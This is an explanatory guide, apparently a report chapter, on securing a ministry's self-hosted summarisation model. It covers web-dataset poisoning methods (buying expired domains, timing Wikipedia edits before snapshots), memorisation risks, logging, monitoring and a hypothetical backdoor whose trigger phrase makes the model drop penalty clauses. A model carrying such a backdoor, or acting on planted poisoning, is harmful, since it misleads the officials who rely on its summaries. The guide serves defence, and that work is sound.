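If the ministry has too few good summaries of its own, it may want to add a public dataset. The NSA and its partners describe two attacks on such data, both from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023).

Split-view poisoning works on image datasets that contain only web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the images. If the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, an attacker can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Anyone who later downloads from those addresses gets the attacker's images instead of the ones the dataset's compilers saw.

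Carlini and colleagues studied ten of these datasets and found that $60 a year or less would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each. In COYO-700M, which lists 747 million images, 0.01% is about 75,000. The NSA and its partners estimate that effective poisoning would cost roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded the images, Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains and logged requests without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a separate test, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of a dataset of about 400 million, which made the resulting model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

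An attacker can carry out frontrunning poisoning by editing a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into one of the snapshots Wikipedia publishes. Many developers use these snapshots for training, and the English edition starts one on the 1st and 20th of each month. The process copies articles in a predictable order, so the attacker can work out when it will reach a given page. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the bad version.

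The prices apply to image datasets, so they don't show what it would cost to poison the ministry's text. An attacker can't use expired domains to poison a text dataset that a hub supplies as complete files, though somebody may have poisoned it before publication.

Hashes stop split-view poisoning if the dataset's compiler publishes one for each item and the downloader discards anything that doesn't match. This also discards items with harmless changes, such as resized images. The NSA and its partners suggest countering frontrunning by copying pages in random order or holding edits for review before publishing a snapshot. They advise organisations that can't properly check uncurated data crawled from the open web not to use it for now. The ministry should probably follow that advice.

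The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends quarantining any external data. The ministry would store the dataset on an isolated system, run automated tests for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks, and move the data to internal systems only after it passed. The tests should catch malware and crude tampering, but a poisoned summary can look like any other summary, so staff should also read a sample. The ministry should prefer a dataset small enough for staff to read in full.

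### The evidence that poisoning is already happening

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote in October 2025 that around 25% of organisations had been victims of AI data poisoning, citing unnamed "other research from 2025". In the March 2026 version, it wrote only that "several organisations" had been victims.

Judging by the date, subject and number, the figure probably comes from a survey commissioned by ISMS.online, a company that sells compliance software. *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) reports that 26% of respondents' businesses had experienced AI data poisoning in the previous 12 months. A market research firm polled 3,001 people who work in information security, 2,000 in the UK and the rest in the US. The previous year's survey had also included Australians.

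There are good reasons to doubt the 26%. Data poisoning is hard to detect, as the Australian guidance warns, yet more respondents reported it than reported ransomware (19%), which victims can hardly miss because the attackers demand money. According to Muncaster, 71% also said their organisation had been fined over data protection in the past year, which is hard to believe because regulators fine only a small fraction of organisations. Some respondents may have counted attempted attacks, ordinary bad data or manipulated prompts. The survey therefore shows only that many security staff believe they have encountered data poisoning.

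The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) removed two other survey figures in the same update. The share of organisations affected by AI-related data leaks changed from "around 65%" to "the majority of surveyed organisations", and the share with breaches of their AI systems changed from 13% to "several". ASD seems to have decided to drop numbers in general, rather than to retreat on poisoning specifically. It revised the text with seven co-sealing agencies, one of which may have questioned the figures, though this is a guess. "Several" is a strange word for about 780 respondents, but it is an improvement because readers can't mistake it for a measured rate.

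Both versions also claim that "joint reporting on AI data security" confirmed that adversaries are already poisoning training data. That reporting is almost certainly the 2025 joint guidance, which ASD helped to write. In it, the NSA and its partners write that malicious actors "employ data poisoning to corrupt the learning process". They name no incident, victim or date, and for that passage they cite only general studies of AI risks and types of attack.

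For the attacks on web datasets, the agencies rely on Carlini and colleagues, who searched two datasets for real cases and found none. They looked for domains that had changed hands and now supplied different images, and the only match was a domain speculator showing advertisements. Their search covered only this type of attack and ended in 2022, so it can't rule out other types or later cases. The agencies may also have secret intelligence. The public sources show that poisoning is cheap and practical, but they don't include a confirmed case of its use.

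### What a fine-tuned model remembers

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the training texts more likely as output. The model may later reproduce names or phrases that are unusual or appear often in those texts, which ANSSI calls "regurgitation". A document store can restrict each user to certain files, but a model can't restrict what it has learned in this way, because the information is spread across weights that all users share. ANSSI therefore considers a model as sensitive as its training data, and tells organisations to assume that anyone who can use the model could extract that data.

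Suppose the ministry collects 5,000 past summaries to fine-tune a model, and 200 of them concern disciplinary cases. A procurement official who asks the fine-tuned model for a sample disciplinary summary might get a colleague's real name. Under ANSSI's R18, an organisation should train a model only on data that its users may legitimately see. The ministry would have to remove the 200 summaries or train a separate model for the personnel department.

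Replacing the names helps, but ANSSI warns that attackers can sometimes still identify people by combining the data with other sources. The ministry could also write artificial examples. It couldn't ask a public chatbot to produce them from real files, because ANSSI's ban on sending sensitive data to such services explicitly covers this use.

R19 recommends that organisations protect the integrity of training data throughout the training cycle, for example by checking a hash or signature. The ministry would sign the dataset once reviewers had approved it and have the training software verify the signature before each run. A valid signature shows only that the data has not changed since the review. The ministry's archive contains a lot of text that suppliers wrote, and a supplier who expected the ministry to train on it could have planted malicious examples there before the review.

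In R21, ANSSI strongly advises against retraining a model directly in production. It also advises against online learning, in which a model learns continuously from live input. If the summariser learned from every document it received, a supplier could slowly train it by sending documents. Retraining should start again in a separate training environment, with selected and tested data, and the model should then go through deployment and production. The NSA and its partners similarly say that organisations must revalidate a model whenever they introduce new data or user feedback.

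The ministry has no training environment, and building one would be expensive. Ordinary full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes for this model. That would fill 14 of the ministry's 80-gigabyte processors, before counting the memory for the documents. A popular alternative called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional weights, called an adapter. Four processors might be enough for that, but the adapter would be as sensitive as its training data.

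The ministry can get shorter summaries in the house style more simply by putting instructions and two or three harmless examples in each request. ANSSI points out that organisations can control access to data they supply at this stage, unlike training data. The ministry tries this first, and it works well enough that fine-tuning isn't worth the trouble.

### What to log

ANSSI's R29 covers logging of the user's query, any processing before it reaches the model, calls to plugins and additional data, any output filtering, and the final answer. It recommends clearly distinguishing what the user wrote from what the model received, because software may reformat or shorten a request. For example, if the web application cuts off the last pages of a long contract and the answer omits a penalty clause on those pages, only a log of the exact input would show that the model never received the clause.

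The ministry also records the hashes of the model and chat template, the software version, the generation settings and whether the official accepted, corrected or rejected the summary. With these details, staff can rerun an old request under the same conditions.

Storing the log costs little. A 30,000-token report takes up about 120 kilobytes as text, so if staff request 500 summaries a day and the log holds two copies of each document, it grows by about 30 gigabytes in 250 working days. Privacy is the harder problem, because the log becomes a second archive of confidential documents. ANSSI tells organisations to follow the French data protection authority's rules on how long they keep user data. The ministry keeps full texts for six months, and document numbers, hashes and settings for longer so that it can still find older documents in its own files.

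### Drift, tampering and backdoors

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends continuously monitoring inputs and outputs, partly because outliers could indicate a backdoor. As a rule of thumb, the NSA and its partners say that slow changes suggest drift, while abrupt, dramatic ones suggest that somebody is trying to compromise the model.

The rule is less useful for a model with fixed weights. If all the summaries get worse overnight, the cause is more likely to be a software update or a changed template than poisoning. A backdoor planted before the ministry downloaded the model would not cause a sudden overall change, because it would affect only the rare documents that contain the trigger.

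Suppose officials normally correct 4% of summaries, or about 20 of the 500 they request each day. The daily number would vary by chance but rarely exceed 33. A rise to 5% would be hard to notice in one day, but over 12 working days it would mean about 300 corrections instead of 240, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Daily and monthly totals can therefore reveal faults and drift, but staff have to look at individual cases to find a backdoor that affects two contracts a month.

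| What staff notice | Common explanation | More worrying explanation | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All summaries change overnight | A software or settings update | Somebody altered the template or weights | Hashes and the change record |
| Corrections rise over several months | New types of document | Staff or software keep adding faulty material to the requests | Which documents need correcting |
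| Summaries omit facts about one supplier | An unusual contract layout | A hidden instruction or a backdoor | The exact text that the model received |
| One answer is gibberish or off the subject | A badly scanned document | A trigger | The same request on the test machine |
| The server tries to connect to the internet | Automatic usage reports | An intruder | Firewall logs and running programs |

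When one document produces a strange summary, staff rerun it several times on the isolated machine. They then repeatedly remove half of the text to find the part that causes the problem. If that part is a sentence addressed to the model, the cause is probably prompt injection. If it is a harmless-looking phrase, they test it in other documents and on another developer's model. A phrase that disrupts only the ministry's model is suspicious, but it could still be an ordinary fault.

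The NSA and its partners also suggest detecting drift by comparing training data with test data. The ministry can't do this because the developer never published the training data. Instead, it uses its own acceptance test results as the baseline and protects them with hashes.

### Updates that never arrive by themselves

If the developer finds a serious fault, it can publish a corrected version and remove the old one from the hub, but it can't change or recall the copy on the ministry's servers. It may not know that the ministry has one.

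The ministry therefore needs one named person, with a deputy, to watch for reported problems in the developer's announcements, on the model's page on the hub and in the notices for the inference server. Public vulnerability databases mainly cover software, so a warning about poisoned weights might appear first in a research paper or a security company's blog.

The ministry installs fixes for serious server flaws within days, after a short test. New versions of the model are less urgent. A new version may write better summaries, but it may also leave out details that the old one included, and staff would have to repeat all the checks and tests. The ministry reviews new releases twice a year and replaces the model sooner only if someone finds a serious fault.

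The agencies differ somewhat on whether models need regular updates. The NSA and its partners say operators need to update models regularly to keep them accurate. ANSSI says most trained models don't need regular changes to their parameters. The NSA-led advice makes sense for a malware detector, which has to recognise new threats. ANSSI's view suits the summariser better, because each request includes the document the model needs.

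A model version that never changes without notice helps an organisation only if it keeps checking whether that version is still safe. Fine-tuning adds to that work, because an adapter made for the old weights may not work properly with the new ones, and the ministry would have to retrain and retest it.

### A report that the model is compromised

Eight months after the launch, a university team reports a backdoor in the ministry's model. When a contract contains a certain phrase, the model leaves out the penalty clauses. The team publishes the phrase and the hashes of the files it tested.

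The duty administrator compares those hashes with the ones in the ministry's registry, and they match. If they hadn't, the report might have concerned someone else's altered copy, and the ministry could have kept its service running while it investigated. Nobody has yet confirmed the finding, but the administrator has authority to stop the service without waiting for proof. A false alarm would cause a few days of inconvenience.

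The software team's coding agent runs on the same weights. The administrator disconnects it first because it can execute commands, then disconnects the summariser a few minutes later.

The ministry then has to find every other copy. Staff can search for the published hashes to find identical files in backups, on the test machine and on any rented server the ministry still uses. This search doesn't find derivative models, because fine-tuning and compression change the files. The registry should list these models, but somebody may have made one without approval. Fine-tuned copies usually keep the same array names and dimensions in their safetensors headers, so staff can search for those. To find compressed copies, staff may need to search for large model files and matching configuration files. Staff also ask whether anyone has used the model's output to train another model, since the fault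 could have passed to it.

Meanwhile, officials write the summaries themselves, following the fallback procedure that the ministry prepared under ANSSI's R15, on working without AI. At half an hour each, 500 summaries a day take 250 hours, or just under 40 minutes for each of 400 officials. They can manage that for a week or two, but probably not for months, so managers drop the summaries that nobody really needs. The procedure works because the ministry rehearsed it once and officials still know how to write a summary.

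A second model from another developer would be an easier fallback than the manual procedure if the ministry had already approved one. The ministry would still need that procedure, because a flaw in the inference server could force it to stop both models.

The service has produced about 85,000 summaries. Staff search the last six months of logs for the phrase. For older files, they use the document numbers to find the originals and search those. They also search for misspellings and partial versions of the phrase, since inexact triggers sometimes work. If the search finds 37 contracts, officials reread all 37 and check every decision that relied on the summaries. The original review should have caught the missing clauses, but some officials may have skipped it.

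Without a published phrase, this would take much longer, because the ministry would have to summarise all its contracts again with a different model and compare the penalties, dates and amounts.

Finding the phrase in a contract doesn't prove that the supplier knew about the backdoor, because the wording could be common or copied from a template. The ministry preserves the logs and affected files, and informs its national cybersecurity agency so that other users can run the same search. It also checks the firewall records for attempts to send data out. If personal data did leak, European data protection law normally gives the ministry 72 hours from discovering the breach to notify the regulator.

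A week later the developer publishes a corrected version. The ministry could install it, go back to an older release, or switch to another developer's model. The older release might have the same fault if the developer trained it on the same data. Staff would already know the corrected version, but if the ministry tests the phrase and nothing happens, this shows only that one trigger has stopped working, and whoever planted it may have planted others.

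The ministry therefore waits for the developer to explain how the backdoor got in. If an intruder altered the finished weights and the developer can restore a clean copy from before the break-in, the corrected version is a reasonable choice. If the cause is still unknown, the ministry should switch to another developer. Either way, the replacement goes through the same verification, isolated loading and testing as the first model, and the ministry adds the published phrase to the tests.

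Once the replacement is approved, administrators mark the old model's hashes as blocked in the registry so that nobody restores it from a backup by mistake. They keep one offline copy as evidence and delete the rest. Ordinary deletion is enough for the original weights, which anyone could download. A version fine-tuned on internal documents would need secure erasure, because its weights could reveal those documents' contents.
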